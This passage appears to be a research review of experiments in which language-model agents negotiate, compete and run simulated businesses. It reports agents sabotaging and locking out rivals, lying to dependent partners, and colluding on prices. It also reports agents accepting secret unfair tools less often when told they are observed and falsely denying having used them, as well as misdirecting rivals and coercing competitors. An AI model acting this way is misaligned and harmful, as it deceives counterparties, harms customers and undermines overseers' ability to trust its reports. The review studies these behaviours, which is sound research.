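A GPT-5.2 seller kept 62.1% of the gains against a GPT-5.2 buyer and 64.8% against the weaker GPT-5-mini buyer, a difference of less than 3 points. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% from a GPT-5.2 seller and 52.3% from a GPT-5-mini seller, a difference of 14.4 points. Some of that difference arose because GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to both buyers. A GPT-5-mini buyer also got 6.7 points more from GPT-5-mini than from GPT-5.2. Only the stronger buyer obtained the remaining 8 points or so, and Anthropic's analysis would have missed this kind of effect.

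GPT-5.2 seems to have won mainly by rejecting a few more offers than GPT-5-mini did, which almost anyone would call hard bargaining. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, negotiations lasted 2.46 rounds and earned it $931 on average. When the roles were reversed, negotiations lasted 2.03 rounds and earned GPT-5-mini $680 on average.

Less capable models also lose money without a stronger opponent. When GPT-4o-mini bargained with a copy of itself, 36.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that left one side with an expected loss, although the prompt told agents to refuse such contracts. None of the flagship models signed one when bargaining with themselves. If a GPT-4o-mini agent signed such a contract with a GPT-5.2 agent, that alone would not be good evidence of foul play.

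### Patience and the maker of the model

A difference in patience changed how the agents split a deal far more than a difference in capability did. Patience here is a discount factor: with each round of haggling, a deal loses 10% of its value for the most patient agents and 60% for the least patient. The researchers told both agents how patient each side was. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between the two GPT models changed the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points. Swapping which side was patient changed it by about 40 points, from 67% when the buyer was the patient one to 26% when the seller was.

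Agents profit from an opponent that is in a hurry, but they take less than they could. In theory, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13% of the gains, and a patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get 91%. When the nine models in the study bargained with copies of themselves, these buyers averaged 40% and 71% respectively. All nine models pulled the split towards the middle, which protects the weaker side.

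The paper attributes 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience and 8% to capability. These figures are limited evidence about unequal agents, because all the factors in the analysis together explain only about 15% of the variation, and the two sides always run on the same model, so there is no gap in capability to measure. The comparison of 17 points with 40 is better evidence, although it depends on how large a difference in patience the researchers chose. Real owners may also hide that they are in a hurry. The toner shop, for example, could leave the forty unshipped orders out of its agent's instructions. The study did not test what happens when one side's patience is secret.

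A model's maker mattered about as much as its capability. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, kept 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, got 66.7% when it bought from those of OpenAI and Alibaba. When two of these flagships bargained with each other, swapping their roles changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. The paper presents this as qualifying the results of Project Deal, in which every agent was a Claude model and the more capable one did better on most measures.

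### Knowing the other side's limit or its wishes

An agent can also have the advantage of knowing more. Huang and colleagues had a supplier and a purchaser haggle over a price for up to ten rounds. In one set of negotiations, the goods cost the supplier 40 and the purchaser would pay up to 120. In the other, these figures were 70 and 150. The researchers changed only what they told the supplier about the purchaser:

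1. nothing extra,
2. a vague hint that it was in a hurry,
3. confirmation that it was in a hurry and had no other supplier,
4. all of this and the most it would pay.

The supplier did best when it knew the purchaser's limit. It then took 56% of the gains in the first set and 68% in the second, at prices of about 85 and 124. An even split would have given prices of 80 and 110. A supplier that knew the purchaser had no alternative and would pay up to 120 in the first set could have held out for almost that much, so these agents used only a small part of their advantage.

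Partial information was less useful. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first set and raised it in the second. In the second set, when the supplier knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative, the two sides almost never reached a deal, which left both with nothing. These results are not very certain because each condition was run only three times. The measure also excludes deals in which the purchaser paid its full limit, which would be the harshest deals.

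Huang and colleagues call this behaviour exploitation. The word fits better if someone took the limit from the buyer's files than if the buyer revealed it by accident.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gives a reason to doubt that better information helps at all. Its agents negotiate ten terms of a car deal, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side cares about some terms more than others and normally doesn't know which matter most to the other. In some trials, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. An agent that used the list well would give way on terms it didn't care about and ask for something valuable in return.

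The outcomes are on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the best possible deal. With no list, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had the list, which gave information about the buyer, the buyers' average rose to 0.719 and the sellers' fell to 0.402. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. With 100 trials in each condition, the buyers' gain is probably not due to chance, but the sellers' loss could well be.

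The agents understood the list, but sellers tended to use it to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different versions of a feature, such as the interior, the buyer got its way in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price correlated much more closely with the first price mentioned than with how much either side cared about money.

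The researchers then made both agents plan an exchange before each offer, stating what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Planning did not make deals more efficient. Among agents that had the lists, it raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

### Agents that ignored their own bargaining position

The strongest evidence that agents don't press every advantage comes from *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), in which models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Some instructions described a strong position, such as a seller with plenty of interest from buyers and no need for money. Others described a weak one, such as a seller who wants to get rid of the house in a recession, or a buyer with a new baby and no other house to consider. If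 agents used these advantages, a seller in a strong position should get more than one in a weak position, and a buyer in a strong position should pay less. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the instructions also described the house and its neighbourhood.

| One side's position | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
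| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Two of the four models settled on the same price in every case. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got $8,700 more than the one who could wait. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the expected direction, and only for buyers. When Shah and colleagues left out the description of the house, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini agreed on $225,000 in all of these cases.

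This result doesn't show that a strong agent would spare a weak one, because each model bargained with a copy of itself and there was no gap in capability. The instructions printed in the paper describe an agent's own position but not the other side's, so a buyer could exploit the seller's desperation only if the seller mentioned it. The weak seller's instructions also still ruled out any price below $225,000, so its desperation changed how its situation was described more than what it stood to lose. The buyer's instructions set a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that sticks to that figure may just be following its instructions.

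Shah and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, adjust to their circumstances. The human negotiators in their data played only the basic version of the game, where they usually settled near $230,000, halfway between the two limits. The study has no results for people in the strong or weak position.

### Older models or different experiments?

Some studies find that agents profit from a weaker party, and others find that its weakness barely affects how they bargain. The age of the models may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues tested small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, whereas the supply-chain study included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. If newer models are better at using leverage, the studies that found little effect are already out of date.

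But GPT-4o-mini took part in both studies. In the house negotiation, it settled on $225,000 however strong or weak either side was. In the supply-chain game, patience changed how the group of oldest models, which included GPT-4o-mini, divided the gains, as it did for the newer groups. This result is for the whole group, not GPT-4o-mini alone. Still, it suggests that older models can respond to leverage when it is a number in their payoff formula and both sides know it, but respond much less to a story about a recession.

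DeepSeek-R1 also provides evidence for both sides of the disagreement. It was the strong model that got large discounts from weak sellers in *The Automated but Risky Game*. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* ran its car negotiations first with a large Qwen model and then with DeepSeek-R1, and draws the same conclusion about current agents in general. A model can therefore beat weaker opponents without being good at using information about them. Its advantage may come from making fewer mistakes and conceding less easily, which would also fit GPT-5.2's tendency to hold out longer.

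The kind of information the agents have probably matters too. A seller that knows the buyer's limit can open with a high price and concede slowly, which takes little planning. Knowing that the buyer cares more about the warranty than the colour helps only a seller that can plan a trade over several turns. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* cites earlier work in which models exploited private information when price was the only issue. This could explain why Huang and colleagues found some benefit from knowing the limit, while knowing priorities backfired.

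Testing a model against itself can also mislead us about how it would fare against others. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 91% of the gains. As a buyer against OpenAI and Google models, Qwen3-Max got only about 60%, so much of its earlier success came from Qwen3-Max being a soft seller. The house and car negotiations both paired a model with itself, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when one company's strong agent bargains with another company's weak one.

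The studies may also disagree for less systematic reasons. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce an earlier negotiation benchmark, which found that results can depend on the choice of model and software configuration. Experimental design seems to explain more of the disagreement than the age of the models, but nobody has yet run the same negotiation on old and new models while varying how the agents learn of a weakness. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and a later model that could plan trades over many turns might gain much more from the same information.

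### False claims

A few of these studies also found that agents made false statements. Shah and colleagues looked for invented alternatives, such as a nonexistent rival offer. Although nobody had told the models to lie, in the basic house negotiation o4-mini made up an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4.1 did the labelling and agreed only moderately with human reviewers, so the differences between these small percentages may not mean much.

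In the supply-chain study, agents sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about how to get more for themselves. Human negotiators often do this too, and a proposal can be both fair and self-serving, so this is weaker evidence of deception than a false statement of fact. The main differences between companies' models remained when agents could exchange only numbers, so the messages can't be the main source of those differences.

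The false statements in Project Deal were odder. One agent, discussing a day out with somebody's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. It had nothing obvious to gain from saying this, and Anthropic suspects it was playing the part of a person chatting online. The agent that paid $65 for the bike complained of holes in its boots, but nobody was likely to believe the complaint, and its owner had asked it to talk like a cowboy down on his luck.

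None of these studies reports whether agents lied more to weaker opponents than to equals, and none varied the chance that a lie would be caught. The agents also had little reason to fear being caught, because the house negotiations ended after five or six turns and the two sides never met again. A reputation for lying could more plausibly hurt an agent in simulated businesses, where agents have lied to suppliers they deal with repeatedly.

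## Controlled experiments on competition and conflict

An agent that can only negotiate has few ways to harm others. It can lie or hold out for a high price, but the other side can usually walk away. Agents that share a computer can also undo each other's work or lock each other out. Since 2024, researchers have put agents in several situations where they might benefit from such behavior.

### Conflicting instructions

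Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three agents each had instructions to convert the same Python program into a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. All three agents in an episode ran on the same Claude model. Each worked from its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and could change the program, which was on a fourth machine. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

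With every model, the agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They shut down rivals' programs, disabled rivals' accounts and disguised their software as somebody else's. Some episodes never settled. Anthropic classed an episode as settled by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on how to stop.

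Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, ended 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120) in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled most of their episodes within two hours.

The 98% figure reflects only how episodes ended, so it includes some in which Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce. More capable models could lock out rivals sooner, and Anthropic concludes that being better at carrying out a task doesn't make a model better at getting along with others.

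The three copies were equally capable, so an agent became weaker only by losing its access. The test therefore can't show whether stronger agents target weaker ones, but it gives some evidence of how an agent treats its rivals once they are helpless. A locked-out rival cannot retaliate, so an agent pursuing only its own task would have kept the others locked out. In the episodes where a lockout turned into a truce, the winner apparently let them back in.

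Some truces still favored one agent. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and wrote in its private reasoning that it should be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments. No agent lied about the results, but the winner had helped to set up the contest in its own favor. In other episodes the agents asked a human to decide, which is probably what most owners would want.

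### False information

Anthropic also tested how easily a liar can mislead its models. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, relying only on reports from four scouts run by scripts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the listener, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so it could find the liar by noticing whose reports contradicted the others.

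As one scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Anthropic compared the models with two policies, one that trusts every scout and one that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy.

This measures how easily models can be exploited. It doesn't show whether they would exploit others, because the scout is scripted and gains nothing from its lies. It does suggest that models differ a lot in their ability to catch lies, which matters in a market that relies on buyers to catch them.

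Weak agents that trusted all reports less would do better against the lying scout but worse in another of Anthropic's tests. In that test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. To do well, an agent had to believe a colleague who disagreed with everybody else.

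Huang and colleagues studied the agent that lies. Two agents controlled simulated drones that explored a grid, where each cell was worth between −1 and 2 points. One agent could see the whole map, and the other depended on it for information. In each round, the informed agent told its partner what four cells were worth. The partner chose a cell, and the informed agent then chose one of the remaining cells. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

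The informed agent lied in 72 of its 128 reports over eight runs of four rounds, and at least 37.5% of its reports were false in every run. It often described a cell worth 2 as worth 1, or the reverse. In an example from Huang and colleagues, it took a cell worth 2 in every round and steered its partner to one worth 1, so it finished with 8 points to the partner's 4. The pair still got the best total available, so the lies only changed who got the better cell. A partner that chose first and knew the truth would presumably have taken it.

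This is exploitation in the sense used here, because the informed agent gained by deceiving a partner that could not check. The partner could not check in any of the runs, so we can't tell whether the agent would have been more honest with a partner that could. The agent also had a motive, because its instructions were to care about its own score whenever the team's score was safe. Many real agents have a similar mix of shared and private goals, for instance when two companies work on a joint project.

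### Pressure to win

One sentence in the prompt can make agents behave worse. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discuss a task over several rounds. For the competitive version, they wrote in the prompt that there could be only one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored the messages for exaggerated self-praise, inflammatory tone, personal attacks and flattery. Higher scores in the table mean more of this behaviour.

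| Task | Ordinary debate | With the threat of removal | With the threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Most of the increase was in self-praise, followed by inflammatory tone and attacks. The essays' factual accuracy score also fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the share of correct answers on the fact-finding task fell from 24% to 20%. Threatened groups of ten models behaved worse than ordinary groups of four, but better than threatened groups of four.

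The fair judge commented after each round on how correct, clear and original each proposal was. Its comments reduced the bad behaviour on every task, but the share of correct answers on the fact-finding task fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesswork that a hard search requires. Having the agents vote on the worst proposal also reduced the bad behaviour. A biased judge, which favoured certain agents regardless of what they wrote, encouraged flattery.

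Boasting in a debate is very different from exploitation, and the scores are for whole groups, so they can't show whether stronger models attacked weaker ones. The judge was also a weak form of oversight, because it assessed the work and did not penalise boasting or insults. It may have helped just by reminding the agents of the task. Still, the threat raised the scores on the two open-ended tasks more than fourfold, even though these models had no grudge and no real stake in staying on the platform.

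Competition can also shape a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. A model wrote two sales pitches for a product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred. They did the same with campaign statements for voters and with posts about news articles for social media users. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The researchers instructed the model to stay truthful.

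The table gives the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged, before and after this second version of the training.

| Type of message | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
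| Posts with disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou mostly report these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound larger. Their headline 14% rise in deceptive marketing means that the deceptive share of Llama's pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. They pair it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the other version of the training. Each test covered 1,024 products, candidates or articles, so Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance. Its posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance.

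Llama's posts became more popular with the simulated users while containing less disinformation. Qwen's pitches became slightly more misleading but hardly sold any better, winning only 50.5% of contests against the untrained model. The results suggest that training on audience approval often makes a model less honest, at least when the training doesn't penalise false claims, but they don't show that a given gain in success comes with a fixed loss of honesty.

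Human readers also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The audience is the weaker party here because it sees the pitch but not the product's record. El and Zou did not vary how much the audience knew, so their experiment can't show whether a model would learn to be more honest with an audience that can check its claims.

### Secret advantages

Many agents will accept an unfair advantage over their rivals. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had four agents play one of two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, may lie about what they are, and risk elimination if they lose a challenge. In Cleanup, they collect apples from an orchard that stops producing if nobody cleans the river. The researchers offered an agent a tool to share with one other player, either a private channel between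 them or strategic hints that only they would see. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to everybody else. The agent could refuse, and the tool worked only if the partner it chose also accepted.

When the offer mentioned unfairness, ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time. When the offer described the same tools neutrally, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, and Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. The two models' refusals when unfairness was mentioned are not very reassuring, since someone recruiting an agent into a scheme is unlikely to call it unfair.

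Another version of the offer raised ethical concerns about the tool, which cut acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less. Three of the four small models still accepted 55–100% of the time. Also mentioning possible penalties, such as disqualification, lowered their acceptance to 33–65%. But Mixtral, one of the larger models, refused the hints when the offer raised only ethical concerns and accepted them 52% of the time when it mentioned penalties as well.

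Many alliances never formed because they required a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but it almost always chose Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Sonnet 4.5 refused. As a result, only 3% of these offers led to a working alliance.

The researchers used four small models to test what happened when the tools worked. In Liar's Bar, a private channel cut agents' challenge rate from about 98% to 31% and raised their scores from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. Nearly three-quarters of their private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. The hints had a similar effect on challenges, but they told the pair to spare each other, so the agents may just have been obeying. Agents with the channel had to think of the pact themselves. In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped scoring. They were weaker only because they lacked the tool, which they did not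 know existed.

Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four models from 2026 under three conditions. In the prompt, they told the agent that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision, told it that no outside evaluator could, or didn't mention observation. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 50 offers that the model accepted.

| Model and offer | No mention of an evaluator | Evaluator can inspect | Evaluator cannot inspect |
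|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unfair hints | 68 | 36 | 68 |
| GPT-5.5, unfair hints | 28 | 2 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, unfair channel | 100 | 20 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5, neutral hints | 100 | 22 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, neutral channel | 100 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 accepted an unfair advantage much less often when the evaluator could see what they did. This is some of the best evidence that telling a model it is being observed changes its willingness to take such an advantage. Sonnet 5 refused whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that could see nothing, so the mention alone seems to have caused the refusals. Both OpenAI models accepted every neutral offer, whether or not they were observed.

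The researchers used five wordings of each prompt, with ten offers per wording. The spread of the results implies that when the evaluator could inspect, Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel every time under one wording and never under the other four. The fifty offers are therefore closer to five independent observations, and a new set of wordings might give quite a different average for Opus 5.

Agents that accepted a tool also reported whether they had done so. When the observer could check the record, the agents nearly always told the truth. When the observer could see only their public report, Sonnet 5 denied accepting a secret tool every time, the two OpenAI models denied it in up to 47% of cases, and Opus 5 never denied it. Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting tools that were open to everyone, so its denials may have little to do with hiding wrongdoing. Across all conditions, agents denied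 accepting a tool in 72 of 456 reports, and in 65 of those 72 they had kept the tool.

Removing private communication may not be enough to stop collusion. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers that all had the same costs. With a private channel, the sellers explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any way to talk, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Such an arrangement harms customers, who are weaker than the sellers only because they can't buy for less elsewhere.

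### Scarce resources and unpleasant jobs

Huang and colleagues had three agents, A, B and C, compete for time on one GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models. Each agent had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the lower rate, and earned $500 for completing it. The agents queued in the order A, B, C. An agent that had just finished a stage could use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front of the queue, which was either free or cost $80.

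In four of six trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage, always for C rather than B. Its reasons included "Creating an ally" and unsettling its competitors without losing anything itself. C helped A in return in four trials and helped B in the other two. When the guarantee was free, A and C tended to take turns, used up all 20 cheap hours and finished their jobs, while B finished nothing.

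B's weakness came from its place in the queue, not from being a worse model. B was already next, so A could gain an ally only by promoting C over B.

It is not clear that A and C did wrong. A whole job takes ten hours, so at most two of the three agents could finish in the cheap period, and none could afford to finish outside it. If nobody had used the guarantee, all three would have completed their first stage by hour 18, leaving two cheap hours, too few for anyone's second stage. The alliance therefore raised the number of finished jobs from none to two, but B lost the first stage it would otherwise have completed and the $500 reward for it. A lottery for the two places would have been just as efficient and fairer to B.

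With an $80 fee, the alliance broke up earlier because A had finished its job and had no reason to pay to do C another favour. Huang and colleagues count fewer cases of monopolisation under the fee, but this didn't help B. By the time B reached the front of the queue, only four cheap hours were left. Its first stage needed six, and running that stage at the higher rate would have cost $900. The measure improved because A and C no longer used the entire cheap period, so a marketplace that judged its rules by this measure could easily conclude too soon that they were working.

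The same paper tested whether agents leave unpleasant work to others. Three agents had five rounds to divide up three steps of a project, which failed unless each step had exactly one agent. When two of the steps took as long as the third but paid a fifth as much, all three trials failed. The agents knew this would happen but still waited for another agent to volunteer. None of them had the power to force the worse steps on a weaker agent, so the result was deadlock rather than exploitation. If one agent had been in charge, it might have assigned those steps to agents that could not refuse.

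Scarcity can also hurt all the competing agents. When agents in one of Anthropic's experiments shared a system with limited capacity and could not coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

### Training an agent to exploit a learner

None of the agents described so far had been trained to exploit a particular opponent. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained one to do this. They used two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, which played simple games repeatedly and learned from their scores. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated after every 20 rounds to earn more against its opponent's current behaviour. The other, the shaper, updated only after five of these 20-round blocks, so it learned which moves made its opponent change in ways that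 benefited the shaper. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

The table gives the average score per round after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 1 if both defect. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss. In chicken, each player wants the other to give way. In the stag hunt, both do best if they cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the other player may not.

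| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's opponent did worse than any victim in the theory of extortion, where a victim can always protect itself by defecting. This opponent could have secured a payoff of at least 1 a round by defecting, but it ended up with 0.10. The shaper cooperated a lot at first, then less, then hardly at all, and by the end its opponent had learned to keep cooperating even though the shaper almost always defected. Shapers did about as well against opponents that started out less cooperative, although it took them longer. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current 20-round block was not enough to produce this effect.

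In the stag hunt, the same method helped both sides because the shaper also benefited from cooperation. When the researchers changed the shaper's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma so that it did best under mutual cooperation, its opponent's score rose from 1.00 to 2.86. An agent's owner could therefore use shaping to establish cooperation as well as to harm a rival.

The method depends on an opponent that keeps training on the results of its interactions. If a company stops training its agent's model before deploying it, a shaper can't retrain it, though it might still influence the agent's behavior within a conversation. The games also allowed only one-word moves. Nobody knows yet whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others, and Garcia Segura and colleagues leave both questions to future work.

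### Authority

*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment on power between agents, took its setting from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse forced an end to it. One agent played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with five open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. They excluded two of the models because they so often failed to keep to their assigned roles.

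Software then rated whether each message was toxic. Telling the guard to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by 25 percentage points compared with leaving its personality unspecified, and telling it to be respectful lowered the share by 12 points. The prisoner's personality mattered less, although the guard was somewhat more toxic towards a peaceful prisoner than towards one with no specified personality. Some toxic behaviour appeared even when the prompts specified no personality for either agent.

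The experiment is better evidence of how agents play roles than of how they use power. A guard agent that insults a prisoner after being told to be abusive is following its script. Every conversation had a guard and a prisoner, so there were no equals to compare them with, and the words "guard" and "prisoner" carry many associations from films and novels. The insults also did the prisoner agent no harm. Anthropic's later experiment gave agents working administrator rights over each other, so the researchers could count lockouts instead of rude messages.

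Campedelli and colleagues also told some agents that their conversation was part of a research study, but this made only a minor difference. That seems to conflict with the large effects of observation on GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The newer models may be more sensitive to oversight. However, the notice in the prison study also mentioned the Stanford experiment, which could have encouraged guards to act out the role, and it did not say that anyone would judge their conduct.

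### What the researchers varied

Many of these experiments never varied the condition they were studying. For example, the software agents always had conflicting instructions, so there is no comparison group with compatible instructions to show how much of the sabotage the conflict caused.

| Condition | Did researchers vary it? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of removal | Yes | Debates with and without the threat |
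| Training to win | Yes | The same model before and after training, or a shaper and an ordinary learner |
| Access to a secret tool | Yes | Games with and without it |
| Stated observation | Yes | Prompts with and without an evaluator or a research notice |
| Cost of capturing a resource | Yes | A free guarantee and one for $80 |
| Conflicting instructions | No | Instructions always conflicted |
| Scarcity of computing time | No | Cheap time was always too short for three jobs |
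| Dependence on another agent's reports | No | The partner could never check |
| Authority | No | There was always a guard and a prisoner |

None of these experiments varied both the capability gap and oversight, and most did not vary the gap at all. In the software conflict, Anthropic changed the model between episodes, but the agents within each episode were equals. In the lying-scout test, the listener's skill varied, but the liar was a script that could not choose its victims. Zeng and Rudzicz came closest on oversight, but they did not tell agents whether the players they would be cheating were strong or weak.

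Their design would be fairly easy to extend. Researchers could offer an agent a secret tool for use against either an equal or a weaker opponent, with and without an evaluator that really checks. They would need a large sample because they would be measuring a difference between two differences. For example, they would need about 700 deals in each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point effect in the made-up example of the lying seller, at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many short negotiations would not be expensive, but running that many four-hour episodes on shared computers would be.

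## Long simulations of businesses and societies

The experiments on conflict lasted a few rounds or a few hours, too short for one agent to become dependent on another. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has a longer simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents each run a vending machine for a simulated year. In 2026 it produced some of the clearest cases of an agent exploiting another's weakness, although the agents that did this often earned less than their rivals.

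### A year of selling snacks

The Arena is the competitive version of a single-agent test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that test, in which an agent manages stock, orders, prices and daily fees, and haggles with suppliers, some of which try to cheat it. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the agent starts with $500 and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score depends only on the final bank balance. Each action uses simulated time, so an agent that answers every email has less time for buying and selling.

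In the Arena, all the machines stand at the same location, and customers nearly always choose the cheapest option. The agents can email each other, trade stock and send money. In the July 2026 round, they knew their rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine. To exploit weaker models, an agent would have had to recognise them by their behaviour.

The instructions strongly emphasize profit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, quotes the prompt for the single-agent test, under which the agent is "expected to do what it takes to maximize profits". *Andon Labs*, an online digest of that company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a threat in the Arena prompt that only the most profitable agents may continue after a year and the others "will be shut down".

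Agents can report one another to the location's management. In the July round, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and management never intervened. Agents could detect a breach and trace it to a particular machine, but only rivals could penalize it, by cutting prices or refusing to trade.

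### A rival that ran out of stock

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 competed against the older Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings, reports that GPT-5.2, under the name Owen, ran out of stock. Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning, "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It then sold goods to GPT-5.2 at markups of 22% to 75%.

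This is very similar to the toner sale. The markup alone is hard bargaining. GPT-5.2 had less stock, though it was not necessarily less capable, and it could have refused to buy. If a chocolate bar cost Opus 4.6 $1, GPT-5.2 paid at most $1.75 and could still have made a profit by selling it for $2.50.

But Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers while keeping its own cheap ones secret. When the subject came up several simulated months later, it falsely denied having done so, as Futurism reports. Businesses are normally free to keep a good supplier secret, but deliberately recommending a bad one is different because the rival relies on advice it can't easily check. The rivals had less information than Opus 4.6, so its conduct meets the definition of exploitation if it gained from it. It probably did, since its rivals' costs went up.

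The bad advice might also have helped cause the shortage that Opus 4.6 later profited from, because a machine that overpays for stock has less money for its next order. That would make the markup look much worse, but neither Claude World nor Futurism reports such a link.

Opus 4.6 also persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. This cartel (an agreement among competitors to keep prices up) harmed customers, who had no cheaper machine nearby. GPT-5.2 could thus lose from the stock sale and gain from the cartel. A count of "concerning actions" that includes both is a poor measure of how an agent treats weaker agents.

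### Making a rival dependent

An early version of Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supply unless the competitor let the model dictate its prices. Andon Labs called the model "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6.

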